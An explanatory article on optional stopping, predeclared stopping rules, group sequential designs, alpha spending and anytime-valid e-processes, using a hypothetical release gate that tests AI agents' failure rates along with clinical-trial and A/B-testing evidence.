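The wait for a significant result can be very long. The formula reaches 1.96 at about 900 observations, but doesn't reach 3 until n is around 10^39. These values show how slowly the excursions grow, but a particular experiment can first reach significance much earlier. Even at the 5% level, 47% of experimenters would still have no significant result after a thousand tests. For anyone with a limited budget, the rows for five, ten or twenty looks matter far more than the one for infinitely many.

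A false positive is certain only if the null hypothesis is also exactly true. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 20% would eventually pass a gate that kept checking forever. For an agent with a 25% failure rate, the evidence against release accumulates faster than chance can offset it, so its probability of ever being released stays well below 100%.

The problem was known before there was a theory of sequential tests. In 1940 the mathematician William Feller suggested that some card-guessing experiments might have seemed to show extrasensory perception because the experimenters stopped when the guesser was on a good run.

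### How common is it?

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked psychologists directly, in a survey from 2012 that Sanborn and Hills cite. They emailed 5,964 academics at major US universities, of whom 2,155 responded, and asked them anonymously whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable practices. Two of the ten are forms of optional stopping:

| Practice | Admitted it, ordinary survey | Admitted it, with an incentive for honesty | Estimated true share |
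|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 56% | 58% | 72% |
| Stopping earlier than planned because the desired result had appeared | 16% | 23% | 36% |

The incentive was a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. Respondents in that group learned that the donation would be larger if they answered truthfully, as judged by an algorithm that used their answers and their guesses about their colleagues. The incentive had little effect on admissions of the first practice but raised admissions of the second, stopping early, by almost half, which suggests that people were more reluctant to admit the second. The last column averages the admissions with two estimates based on what respondents believed about other psychologists.

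Almost two-thirds of the people contacted didn't respond, and a third of those who started the survey didn't finish it. Respondents also reported only whether they had ever done these things, not how often. In a smaller follow-up survey covering 25 practices, people could say how often, and 64% of the admissions were for "once or twice". The first survey therefore shows that a majority of these psychologists had extended a study after looking at the results, but not what share of published studies this affected.

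Most of those who admitted to either practice thought it was defensible, rating it about 1.8 on average on a scale where 2 meant "yes". Similarly, Ludbrook writes that laboratory experimenters are surprised when he tells them they shouldn't analyse their results partway through without a correction.

Medical researchers have long looked at results as they accumulate. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a 1976 paper, says that not looking for the length of a trial would take "superhuman willpower or completely chaotic records". Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials from about the same time. The investigators had set the number of patients in advance in 34 trials, but 33 had analysed the results while the trial was running, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

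Practice has improved since then. *Approaches to multiplicity in publicly funded pragmatic randomised controlled trials* found 41 trials with interim analyses, of which 28 made some allowance for the repeated looks at the data and 13 made none.

Online experiments are closer to the release gate, because results arrive continuously and a company acts on them. In an A/B test, a website randomly shows each visitor one of two or more versions of a page and compares the responses. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) studied 2,101 such experiments that companies began in April 2014 on the Optimizely platform. Its dashboard displayed a running measure of significance and labelled a version a "winner" when that measure crossed a threshold. Users could end an experiment at any time.

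The researchers had daily records, so they could check whether experiments were more likely to end just after crossing a threshold than just before. They estimate that 57% of the experimenters with results near the 90% confidence level based their decision to stop on it. Among those experimenters, they estimate that the false discovery rate rose from 33% to 42%. This rate is the share of significant results that are null effects, so it depends on both the test and how many of the ideas work. Another version of the study, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, dated December 2018, reports that 73% of experimenters stopped when a positive effect reached 90% confidence, and that the false discovery rate rose from 33% to 40%. The estimated size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on the analysis.

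More recently, Miller and Hosanagar (2025) reached a different conclusion in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*. They analysed the p-values from 2,270 experiments by 242 firms and found essentially no evidence that experimenters had chosen when to stop, or re-analysed their data, to reach significance. Their simulations indicate that they would have detected even a modest amount of p-hacking. They suggest that firms learn from experience and have less to gain from a false positive than academics do, because a useless change to a website doesn't earn money.

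The two studies used different data and methods, and neither settles how common optional stopping is in industry. Berman and colleagues observed decisions to stop as they happened, which is more direct evidence, but their data come from 2014, the year before the platform introduced sequential tests. They also point out that people who run experiments don't always share their company's incentives. For example, an agency that tests its own advertising campaign benefits from a significant result whether or not the effect is real. A team whose launch depends on a release gate could have a similar incentive.

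Most of the false discoveries in these data, too, would occur without optional stopping. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) estimates that 28% to 37% of the significant results in 2,766 experiments were null effects. Berman and colleagues' 33% false discovery rate before any optional stopping falls within that range. Around 70% of the changes that companies tried had no effect, so even properly run tests produce many false positives.

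### Exaggerated estimates

Early stopping also distorts the estimate of an agent's failure rate. The gate with three looks releases an agent only after 0 failures in 14 trials, 1 in 22 or 2 in 30, so the observed failure rate of released agents is never above 6.7%, whatever their true rate. Among released agents, the observed rate averages 2.9% for acceptable agents with a true rate of 10%, and 2.6% for unacceptable agents with a true rate of 20%. The average is slightly lower for the unacceptable agents because a larger share of those released had no failures in their first 14 trials.

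Declaring the stopping rule in advance does not remove the bias in the observed failure rate. Wald's test keeps the false-release rate under control, but when it releases an agent after 25 trials without a failure, the observed failure rate of zero is probably lower than the true rate.

Medical researchers have argued about the same effect in trials that stopped early because a treatment seemed to work. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 that addressed the same questions but did not stop early. The relative risk (the risk in treated patients divided by the risk in the control group) was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. If the other trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, those that stopped early would typically have found a cut of about 43%. The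 gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 events (deaths, heart attacks or whatever the trial was counting). Consistent with the gate example, the gap did not depend on whether the trial had a formal stopping rule.

Critics replied that this comparison makes the exaggeration look larger than it is, because trials that could have stopped early but didn't are a selected group too. The three-look gate shows how this works. Take only agents with a true failure rate of 10%:

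| | Share of agents | Average observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released at trial 14 or 22 | 38% | 1.8% |
| Tested for all 30 trials | 62% | 12.7% |

Every agent here has the same true rate. The early releases look about 8 points too good and the rest almost 3 points too bad, so comparing the two groups would suggest an exaggeration of 11 points. If the company instead divides all the failures by all the trials, it gets exactly 10% on average, which again follows from Wald's identity, applied to the count of failures. Schou and Marschner (2013) make the corresponding argument for medicine in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping*. Leaving out the trials that stopped early makes a treatment look worse than it is, while a pooled analysis that includes every trial has very little bias.

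Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Early stopping matters little to someone who pools every trial of a treatment, but someone who reads one trial because it stopped early and made the news should expect the benefit to be smaller than reported. A company with a single agent that has just passed its gate should likewise expect the agent to perform less well than its result suggests. If the company also wants to estimate the failure rate, it can run a fixed number of new trials after the release decision and use only those.

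## Why must the rule be written before the data, and can it be changed later?

The gate that looks after 14, 22 and 30 trials has a false-release rate of 8.6%. Anyone can check that figure, because the example says when the company will look and what it will do each time. A company that makes up its mind as it goes along leaves nothing comparable to calculate from. The argument for writing the rule first rests on four claims:

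1. An error rate is a property of a procedure, over all the data that the procedure might have met.
2. The data in hand don't reveal which procedure produced them.
3. If someone chooses the rule after seeing the data, nobody can calculate its error rate.
4. Even an honest experimenter can't say reliably what they would have done with different data.

If all four are true, an experimenter who wants a known error rate has to fix the rule before seeing the data.

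### What an error rate describes

A company that advertises a false-release rate of at most 5% is describing how often its gate would release unacceptable agents over many uses, not whether a particular release is a mistake. Calculating that rate requires knowing what the gate would do with every possible sequence of results, including those that never occurred.

This is true by definition, and people who have no use for error rates can accept it. Some of them find it absurd that a number used to describe an experiment should depend on things that didn't happen. That objection is a reason to use a different number, but it doesn't make the claim false.

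The definition leaves open how much counts as one procedure. Suppose a scientist gets a p-value of 7%, runs a second experiment to check, gets 3%, and announces the result. The scientist would have announced the first result if it had been significant, so there were two chances to make a false announcement, and the probability of making one is nearly 10%. The second experiment taken alone still has an error rate of 5%, because its data are new. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning would make every test in a scientist's career part of a single procedure. A sensible way to limit the procedure is by the decision being made, so that it includes every test that could lead to the release of this agent but no tests of other products.

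### One set of results, four error rates

Suppose an agent fails trial 3 and passes the other 21 of its first 22 trials, and the company then releases it. At least four different procedures would have led to the same release at the same moment:

| What the company was going to do | False-release rate |
|---|---|
| Run 22 trials and release with at most one failure | 4.8% |
| Look after 14 and 22 trials | 7.0% |
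| Look after 14, 22 and 30 trials | 8.6% |
| Look after every trial up to the 112th | about 17% |

Only the company that fixed 22 trials in advance is within its limit. Part of the third and fourth companies' rates comes from trials they never ran, because they would have kept testing if trial 22 had gone badly.

The results can sometimes rule out a procedure, but they can't narrow the possibilities down to one. If the single failure had come at trial 18, the first 14 trials would all have been passes, and a company that looked at trial 14 would have released the agent then. An unusual sample size such as 22 might make a reader suspicious, but a fixed plan can have any sample size.

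### Rules written afterwards

A company that has already seen its 22 results can easily write a rule that fits them and has an acceptable error rate. An agent with a 20% failure rate has a 4.8% chance of being released under the rule "run 22 trials and release with at most one failure". That chance drops to 0.18% if the rule is "release the agent if it fails trial 3 and passes the other 21".

The second rule is ridiculous, but it shows what is wrong with the first. For any sequence of results, one can write a rule that would release the agent on that sequence and almost no other. A company that wrote its rules this way after seeing the results could release every agent it tested and report a tiny error rate for each, while its real false-release rate was 100%.

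Most companies would be more restrained than that, and outsiders can sometimes put an upper limit on the error rate even if they can't calculate it exactly. Suppose they know that the company would never run more than 112 trials and would release the agent only if the ordinary p-value was below 5% at the time. Then the false-release rate can't be higher than 17%, the rate for looking after every trial, no matter how the company decided when to stop. That upper limit is more than three times the one the company wanted. If the company set no maximum number of trials, the upper limit rises to 100%.

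Some tests are designed so that even this worst case is only 5%. With those tests, the company has much less reason to decide in advance when to stop, but it still has to choose the test before collecting data.

### Can the company just say what it would have done?

A company could answer that it always meant to stop at 22. If that is true, its false-release rate was 4.8% even without a written plan, and writing the plan down would only have let other people check the claim.

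One reason for doubt is that people misremember their earlier judgements once they know the outcome. Before Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results. When the students were later asked to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The students were recalling forecasts rather than decisions to end an experiment, so the study supports the claim only indirectly.

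The company may never have considered what it would have done with two failures at trial 22, but the calculation requires a specified action for that case and every other one.

Declaring a rule doesn't require knowing what one would do in every imaginable situation, though critics sometimes call the whole idea hopeless because no one knows this. If the company writes "112 trials, release with at most 15 failures" and then follows it, the rule covers every case. If something unforeseen forces the company to depart from the rule, it can report the departure and stop claiming the original error rate.

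A program that decides when to stop can also serve as the declared rule, provided that nobody edited it after seeing results. Anyone can run it on simulated agents and count the false releases.

A rule declared in advance can still be a bad one. A company could declare that it will check the p-value after every trial up to the 112th, follow that plan exactly, and release 17% of the agents that have a 20% failure rate. Declaring the rule does let others calculate that 17% and object to it.

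### Rubin's objection

Contrary to the usual view, Rubin (2024) argues in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* that questionable research practices, including optional stopping, usually don't inflate the relevant Type I error rate, and that the exceptions are easy to identify and correct. He accepts that researchers engage in these practices, and he doesn't defend hiding relevant information.

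He defines the error rate as how often a researcher would decide to reject a true null hypothesis over a long run of random samples, in an imaginary situation where chance in the sampling is the only source of error. The inference that the researcher reports determines which long run to imagine. He argues that readers can therefore work out the error rate from the reported inference, without a registered plan and without knowing how the researcher planned or chose the test. He disagrees with the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that how well a result supports a claim depends partly on how the testing procedure would have behaved with other data.

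Applied to the gate, the argument would go roughly like this. A company checks its results at trial 14, continues testing, and releases its agent at trial 22 with one failure. It reports "one failure in 22 trials, p = 4.8%". This means that among many samples of 22 trials from an agent with a 20% failure rate, 4.8% would have at most one failure. That is true even though the company checked its results earlier.

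Rubin also describes a case in which the error rate does rise. A researcher runs three tests of one null hypothesis, each at the 5% level, and will reject it if any of the three is significant. The error rate for that decision is 14.3%, which is inflated if the researcher meant to hold it to 5%. Rubin says this multiple-testing problem underlies optional stopping and several other practices.

A release gate fits that description because the company is prepared to release the agent after any of the three looks, and there is only one decision. So by his own standard the gate's error rate is inflated, and he and the defenders of predeclaration would calculate it the same way. The rate is 8.6% rather than 14.3%, mainly because the looks share data.

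The 4.8% figure also doesn't describe this company's gate, because it is the rate for a gate with a single look at trial 22. In this company's gate, an unacceptable agent reaches trial 22 only if it has failed at least once in the first 14 trials. Of the agents with a 20% failure rate that get that far, the company releases 2.7% at trial 22. By then it has released 7.0% of all the agents with that failure rate that entered the gate. In basic science, the long run is often a thought experiment, so researchers have some freedom to choose which one to imagine. But a company that keeps putting agents through the same gate has a real long run, and its customers receive the agents it releases.

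Rubin's claim that inflation is easy to spot also depends on the researcher reporting the earlier looks. A reader who sees only "one failure in 22 trials" can't tell that there were two chances to pass.

Rubin's argument about what counts as inflation is stronger. A researcher who openly sets alpha at 10% has a higher error rate than is customary, but not an inflated one. Similarly, a company that declares three looks and an 8.6% false-release rate has not inflated its error rate. Rubin is also right that a Type I error rate accounts only for chance in sampling, and not for what he calls theoretical errors, such as a badly chosen population or a measure that doesn't capture what the researcher wants to study. If the company's trials are much easier than its customers' work, the agent may be unacceptable in use even if the company follows its stopping rule carefully. Rubin thinks these errors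 explain failed replications in science better than inflated error rates do. That may well be true, but it doesn't justify accepting extra errors that the company can avoid by writing down a plan.

### Planned looks with stricter thresholds

A tester can fix the rule in advance and still look at the data before the end. In a group sequential design, the tester analyses the data after each planned batch. Each interim look (an analysis before the planned end at which the test may stop) has a threshold strict enough to keep the total Type I error at alpha.

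In 1974, Klim McPherson, who had helped to calculate the 1969 table of repeated tests, explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how to correct for repeated looks at the data. An investigator who looks ten times and requires a p-value below 1.07% each time, instead of 5%, reduces the overall false-positive rate from 19% to 5%. McPherson also told readers to put the number and timing of the looks in the trial's protocol, the document that sets out how investigators will run it.

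The threshold doesn't have to be the same each time. For five equally spaced looks and an overall two-sided error rate of 5%, three well-known schemes require these p-values:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% | 5% |

Pocock's constant threshold gives the best chance of stopping early. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 scheme makes stopping early very hard but leaves the last test close to an ordinary one. Under Haybittle and Peto's cruder rule, researchers stop early only for overwhelming evidence and otherwise test at the end as usual, which puts the overall error rate very slightly above 5%.

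To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial with five analyses using Pocock's thresholds needs a maximum sample about 21% larger than a trial with a single analysis. With O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, the increase is under 3%. Pocock's thresholds can also make a result awkward to explain. In his lymphoma example, the final p-value was just under 5% but didn't count as significant. Statisticians debated which thresholds to use through the 1980s and 1990s, and most came to prefer conservative ones like those of O'Brien and Fleming.

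To see the trade-off, suppose the company adds one look at the data halfway through the release gate's 112 trials. Under an ordinary 5% test at trial 56, it would release the agent if there had been five or fewer failures.

| Release at trial 56 with | Release at trial 112 with | False release | False block | Average trials for a 10% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no look) | 15 or fewer | 4.7% | 9.2% | 112 |
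| 5 or fewer | 15 or fewer | 5.8% | 8.7% | 84 |
| 5 or fewer | 14 or fewer | 4.0% | 13.6% | 84 |
| 3 or fewer | 15 or fewer | 4.7% | 9.2% | 102 |

Adding the look without changing anything else, as in the second row, breaks the 5% limit. The company can fix this by allowing only 14 failures at the end, but then it blocks too many good agents and would have to plan a longer test. Or it can allow only three failures at trial 56, which keeps both error rates within a tenth of a percentage point of their values without the look. But the look is then of little use, because only 18% of agents with a 10% failure rate pass at the halfway point, compared with 51% if five failures are allowed.

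### Alpha spending

McPherson's threshold assumes exactly ten equally spaced looks, but real schedules slip. If a monitoring committee can't meet on the planned date, the look planned for the halfway point might happen at 60% instead. The schedule can also slip when patients join more slowly than expected.

Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem in 1983 with alpha spending. The tester fixes a function in advance instead of fixing the looks. For each fraction t of the planned maximum sample, the function gives how much of the total Type I error the test may have used by that point. It starts at zero and reaches alpha when t = 1. At each look, the tester works out how much error the earlier looks have used and sets the threshold so that the running total stays within the amount the function allows.

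Two common functions imitate the schemes in the table above. For an alpha of 5% they are

Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Share of the planned sample | Pocock type | O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

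If the company adopts the O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function, the function allows a false-release rate of up to 0.6% by trial 56. Releasing agents with three failures or fewer uses 0.2%, and allowing a fourth failure would use 0.7%, so the cutoff is three. If the staff are busy and the look happens at trial 70 instead, the function allows 1.3%. Releasing agents with six failures or fewer uses 0.8%, and allowing a seventh would use 2.0%, so the cutoff is six. The company could also hold both looks and keep the final cutoff at 15 failures, and its false-release rate would be about 4.9%.

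This adds flexibility, since the company doesn't have to declare every detail in advance. It has to fix the function, the maximum number of trials and the final verdict, but it can leave the dates open.

The method assumes that the results don't influence the dates of the looks. Suppose the company watches the running count all the time and calls an official look only when the agent is about to pass. It is then looking after every trial but calculating each threshold as if it had looked only once or twice. Lan and DeMets reported in 1989 that a milder version of this, looking more often once the results come near the boundary, usually does little harm, but someone who deliberately timed the looks to get a pass could do more.

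### Changing the design partway through

Sometimes the plan turns out to be wrong. For example, the trials cost more than expected, or the company decides it has to release the agent sooner. Whether the company can change the plan depends on its reason for the change and on what data it has seen.

A change to the rule is harmless if the reason for it is unrelated to the results. If the test server fails permanently after trial 90, the company can analyse the 90 trials as a fixed sample, which allows 11 failures and has a false-release rate of 3.8%. This works only if the company would have stopped at 90 whatever the count was. If someone had seen the count and could have found another server, an outsider has reason to wonder whether the count influenced the decision to stop. The company can also stop early and block the agent at any time, because blocking can't add to the false releases.

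A change prompted by the results is more difficult, but it is possible under the conditional error principle. Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger used this principle in 1995, and Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer generalized it in 2001. When making the change, the tester calculates the probability that the original plan would reject the null hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming that the null hypothesis is true. The tester may then replace the rest of the plan with any new design whose probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is no higher.

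Take the company that found three failures after 40 of its 112 planned trials and wanted to release the agent at once. Under the original plan the agent would pass if it had at most 12 more failures in the remaining 72 trials. An agent with a 20% failure rate does that 29.5% of the time. The company can therefore put in place of those 72 trials any test that such an agent passes no more than 29.5% of the time:

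| What follows trial 40 | 20% agent passes | 10% agent passes | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 trials, at most 12 failures (the original plan) | 29.5% | 97.5% | Yes |
| 36 trials, at most 5 failures | 24.6% | 85.5% | Yes |
| 18 trials, at most 2 failures | 27.1% | 73.4% | Yes |
| 6 trials, no failures | 26.2% | 53.1% | Yes |
| Release the agent now | 100% | 100% | No |

So a hurried company can run fewer than 72 trials, but it still has to run some. With six clean trials, it could release the agent at trial 46, the same point at which the SPRT would have released an agent with three failures. This shortcut is risky for the company, because an agent with a 10% failure rate passes it only about half the time but was almost certain to pass the original test.

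The principle works because the overall error rate is an average. For an agent with a 20% failure rate, the chance of release depends on how many failures it has had by trial 40: 29.5% with three, 12.3% with five and 1.5% with eight. Averaged over all possible counts, weighted by how often each occurs, the chance is the original 4.7%. If the company never makes a change that raises the chance of release given the results so far, the average can't go up.

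For the same reason, a company can't reverse a failed test by extending it. At trial 112, with 17 failures, the original plan has ended with the agent blocked. The chance of release under that plan is now zero, so no extension that could release the agent is allowed.

The conditional error principle still requires a predeclared plan, because the 29.5% is calculated from the original plan. A company that had never declared one would have no limit to stay under, and could invent whichever plan gave the highest limit. The new design must also be fixed before the next trial, for the same reasons as the old one.

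It is usually better to plan for the change in advance. Anastasios Tsiatis and Cyrus Mehta showed in 2003 that for any adaptive design of this kind, an ordinary group sequential test with preplanned looks does at least as well and tends to reach the right conclusion sooner. Their comparison lets the group sequential test look at the data as often as the adaptive design could have stopped. Because each look costs money, planned adaptation can still make sense in practice. The principle is useful as insurance against surprises, but a company that expects to want a shorter test should plan one from the start.

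### What drug regulators require

Clinical trials are the field with the most practice enforcing these ideas. The main document is still *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, known as E9, adopted in 1998 by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common technical rules. Under E9, investigators should plan all interim analyses in advance and describe them in the protocol. Before the first interim analysis, they should set the schedule, or at least the considerations that will govern it, along with the guidelines for stopping and their statistical properties. Because E9 accepts those considerations in place of a fixed schedule, it leaves room for alpha spending.

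E9 also says that if investigators need an interim analysis they didn't plan, they should amend the protocol before they gain access to results that show how the treatments compare. The rule can therefore be changed long after the trial has started, as long as the investigators don't yet have access to those results. If an unplanned analysis goes ahead anyway, the final report should explain why it was necessary and how much bias it may have caused.

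The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs calls for the sponsor to settle the details before the trial begins, including the expected number and timing of interim analyses, the kind of adaptation, the statistical methods, and the algorithm for choosing the adaptation. This is because without a complete specification there may be no way to control the Type I error, and outsiders can't be confident that nobody changed the design in response to the data. The guidance also recommends keeping comparative interim results from the people running the trial. A declared rule doesn't help much if people who know those results can influence how investigators collect the remaining data.

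ICH's draft guideline *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), usually called E20, would give regulators a common position on adaptive designs in confirmatory trials, the large ones meant to establish whether a treatment works. According to *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, the European Medicines Agency's page on the draft, such trials may make "pre-specified modifications" based on an interim analysis. *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials*, a trade summary, defines an adaptive design as the FDA did in 2019. pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials* lists control of the Type I error, sound estimates of the treatment's effect and trial integrity among the draft's main principles. The draft doesn't prescribe particular statistical methods, so a sponsor can choose between, say, Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming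 thresholds but has to do so beforehand.

E20 was still a draft in June 2026. ICH had endorsed the text for consultation on 25 June 2025, and FDA published the US version, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), that September, labeled "Not for implementation". At its June 2026 meeting, the ICH Assembly adopted an annex to its guideline on good clinical practice (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*). RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* does not list E20 among the guidelines adopted or moving forward at that meeting.

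The companies that would have to follow it have mostly objected to other things. RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20* reported in February 2026 that industry groups welcomed a common standard but disliked having to justify choosing an adaptive design. According to one response, many of the draft's considerations apply just as much to conventional trials, which don't require this justification. The release gate example supports that point, because the plain 112-trial test also has a stopping rule, and its 4.7% depends just as much on the company having kept to it.

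## Which tests keep their error rate whenever sampling stops?

An anytime-valid test keeps its Type I error rate at or below alpha whenever sampling stops, whatever the reason. A company using one could check the count after every trial, stop because the money ran out, or continue because a manager had a hunch, and its limit on false releases would be the same. A group sequential test keeps its error rate only if the tester stops by the final look and doesn't let the results decide when to look.

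The SPRT is almost a test of this kind already.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains these tests through a betting game. A bettor who believes the agent is better than the null hypothesis allows starts with one unit of money and, before each trial, stakes some of their money on a pass. The odds are fair for an agent that fails exactly 20% of the time. Such an agent passes with probability 0.8, so each unit staked returns 1.25 units after a pass and nothing after a failure.

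Suppose the bettor always stakes half of what they have. A pass then multiplies their wealth by 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.125, and a failure multiplies it by 0.5. The SPRT multiplies its likelihood ratio by the same factors, so the ratio after any number of trials is this bettor's wealth.

If the agent's true failure rate is p, the expected factor on each trial is

1.125 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 1.125 − 0.625p.

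The expected factor by which each bet multiplies the bettor's wealth is exactly 1 at a failure rate of 20% and lower at every higher rate (0.97 at 25%, for example). The bettor therefore can't expect to make money from an unacceptable agent. At a failure rate of 10%, the expected factor is 1.0625, and the bettor's wealth tends to grow. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis that the agent is unacceptable.

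However a bettor chooses when to stop, their expected wealth at that moment is at most one unit, as long as the choice doesn't use information about results still to come. This is because stopping is equivalent to staking nothing from then on, which leaves their wealth unchanged.

An e-process is a running, nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one at every stopping time. If the null hypothesis covers a range of failure rates, this bound must hold for each of them, as it does here. The value of an e-process at a stopping time is an e-value. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the "e" stands for both "evidence" and "expectation".

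### Ville's inequality

In his 1939 thesis, the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that a bettor who starts such a game with one unit has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k units.

Suppose the bettor stops on reaching k units, or at trial n if that hasn't happened by then. Their final wealth is at least k if they reach k and at least 0 otherwise, so their expected final wealth is at least k times the probability of reaching k by trial n. That expected wealth is also at most 1, so the probability is at most 1/k. This is true for every n, so the probability of ever reaching k is also at most 1/k.

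To keep the Type I error at or below alpha, a tester can therefore reject the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 units for an alpha of 5%. If testing continued forever, an agent that fails exactly 20% of the time would eventually pass an ordinary test that is repeated as data arrive, but it would have at least a 95% chance of never reaching the e-process's threshold.

The proof requires only that the next factor has an expected value of at most 1, whatever has happened so far, so the trials don't have to be independent. The limit would still hold if an unacceptable agent's failure rate drifted from trial to trial, as long as it never fell below 20%.

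### Carrying on after a block

Under the SPRT, the company blocks the agent when the ratio falls to 0.105. If it instead keeps running trials in the hope of a release, it is using the SPRT without its lower boundary, which *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) identifies as the basic anytime-valid test. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an unacceptable agent's ratio ever reaches 18 is at most 1/18, or 5.6%.

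An agent with a 20% failure rate has about a 5.2% chance of being released if the company keeps testing after a block, compared with 4.8% if it respects its blocks. The increase is small because the bettor has at most 0.105 units left after a block, and the chance of turning that into 18 is at most 0.105/18, or 0.6%. The company can bring the overall limit down to 5% by raising the release threshold to 20, which adds one trial to a run with no failures.

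An acceptable agent benefits much more from the extra trials. If an agent has a 10% failure rate, the wealth of someone betting on it grows in the long run, so a company that never gave up testing would be certain to release it eventually. Statisticians call this a test of power one. The company would release the agent after a long delay, averaging about 150 further trials, instead of falsely blocking it.

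The company couldn't extend the fixed-sample test after it ended with 17 failures in 112 trials. If the company had declared the e-process instead, the bettor would have had 0.55 units left at that point and testing could have continued. If the agent's true failure rate were 20%, the bettor would have had at most a 2.8% chance of going on to reach 20 units. But the company can't switch to the e-process after the agent fails the fixed-sample test, because that would give the agent two chances to pass.

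Without a lower boundary, the test never concludes that an agent is unacceptable. The company can give up at any time without affecting the false-release rate, but nothing then limits the false-block rate. To limit it, the company needs a second bettor who bets on failures, at odds that are fair for an agent with a 10% failure rate. With matching stakes, the second bettor's wealth is always one divided by the first bettor's. If the company blocks the agent when the second bettor reaches 10 units, the false-block rate is at most 10% by Ville's inequality. The first bettor then has 0.10 units, so using both bettors is the same as running the cautious SPRT with boundaries of 20 and 0.10.

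### How much to stake

If an agent fails 10% of the time, staking half maximizes the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. The logarithm is the natural scale because the gains multiply. In general, if the bettor expects a failure rate of q, the best stake by this measure is 1 − q/0.2 of their wealth, which is three-quarters for an agent that fails 5% of the time and everything for one that never fails.

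The company doesn't know the true failure rate, and a badly chosen stake wastes data. It can instead divide the initial unit among many bettors, each assuming a different failure rate, and add up their wealth. The total is still an e-process, because an average of quantities with expected values of at most one also has an expected value of at most one. Ville and Wald both used this approach, called the method of mixtures, and Herbert Robbins and his colleagues developed it further from the 1960s. Ramesh Johari and colleagues later adapted it for A/B tests on websites, where experimenters watch results as they arrive and rarely know how large an effect to expect.

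At the gate, suppose the company spreads the unit evenly over all failure rates from 0% to 20%:

| Results | Wealth, always staking half | Wealth, spread over 0–20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trials, no failures | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| 40 trials, 3 failures | 9.8 | 5.8 |

If an agent never fails, the mixture releases it after 20 trials instead of 26, because part of the money was bet on very low failure rates. The mixture does worse than the simple bet after three failures in forty trials, because the observed rate is close to the 10% that the simple bet was designed for.

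A bettor can also estimate the failure rate from the trials so far and set each stake accordingly. However crude the estimate, the Type I error is still under control. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the observed failure rate unadjusted. After ten trials without a failure, the observed rate is zero, so the bettor would stake everything, and a single failure would leave them with nothing to bet on later trials, however good the agent was. Slightly smoothing the estimate avoids this.

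A bettor can also mix over the size of the stake. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, average a bettor's wealth over every fraction of a basic stake, from none of it to all of it. After n observations, the average is at least 1/(e(n + 1)) of the wealth from the best fraction, where e is about 2.718. This guarantee is useful because the factor lost by averaging grows only in proportion to n, while the wealth from good bets grows exponentially.

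### Confidence sequences

An e-process tests one hypothesis, but the same idea can give a range of plausible failure rates. Each possible rate gets its own bettor, who plays at odds that are fair if that rate is the true one. At any moment, the 95% confidence sequence consists of the rates whose bettors hold less than 20 units. The bettor playing against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that the range never excludes the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance of containing the true rate only at one sample size, fixed in advance.

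The range has to be wider as a result. For three failures in forty trials, the standard 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 20.4%. If each bettor spreads their unit evenly over all failure rates from 0% to 100%, the confidence sequence runs from 0.5% to 27.8%.

A confidence sequence is useful for a company that releases an agent early and then has to tell customers how often it fails. It doesn't correct the downward bias in the observed failure rate, but its range remains valid despite the early stopping.

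### The cost in trials

Under the fixed-sample test, the company releases an agent with 15 failures in 112 trials, when the likelihood ratio is only 2.8. The anytime-valid test requires a likelihood ratio of 20. Its threshold is higher because it has to control the error rate across every look the company might take at the data, including looks long after trial 112.

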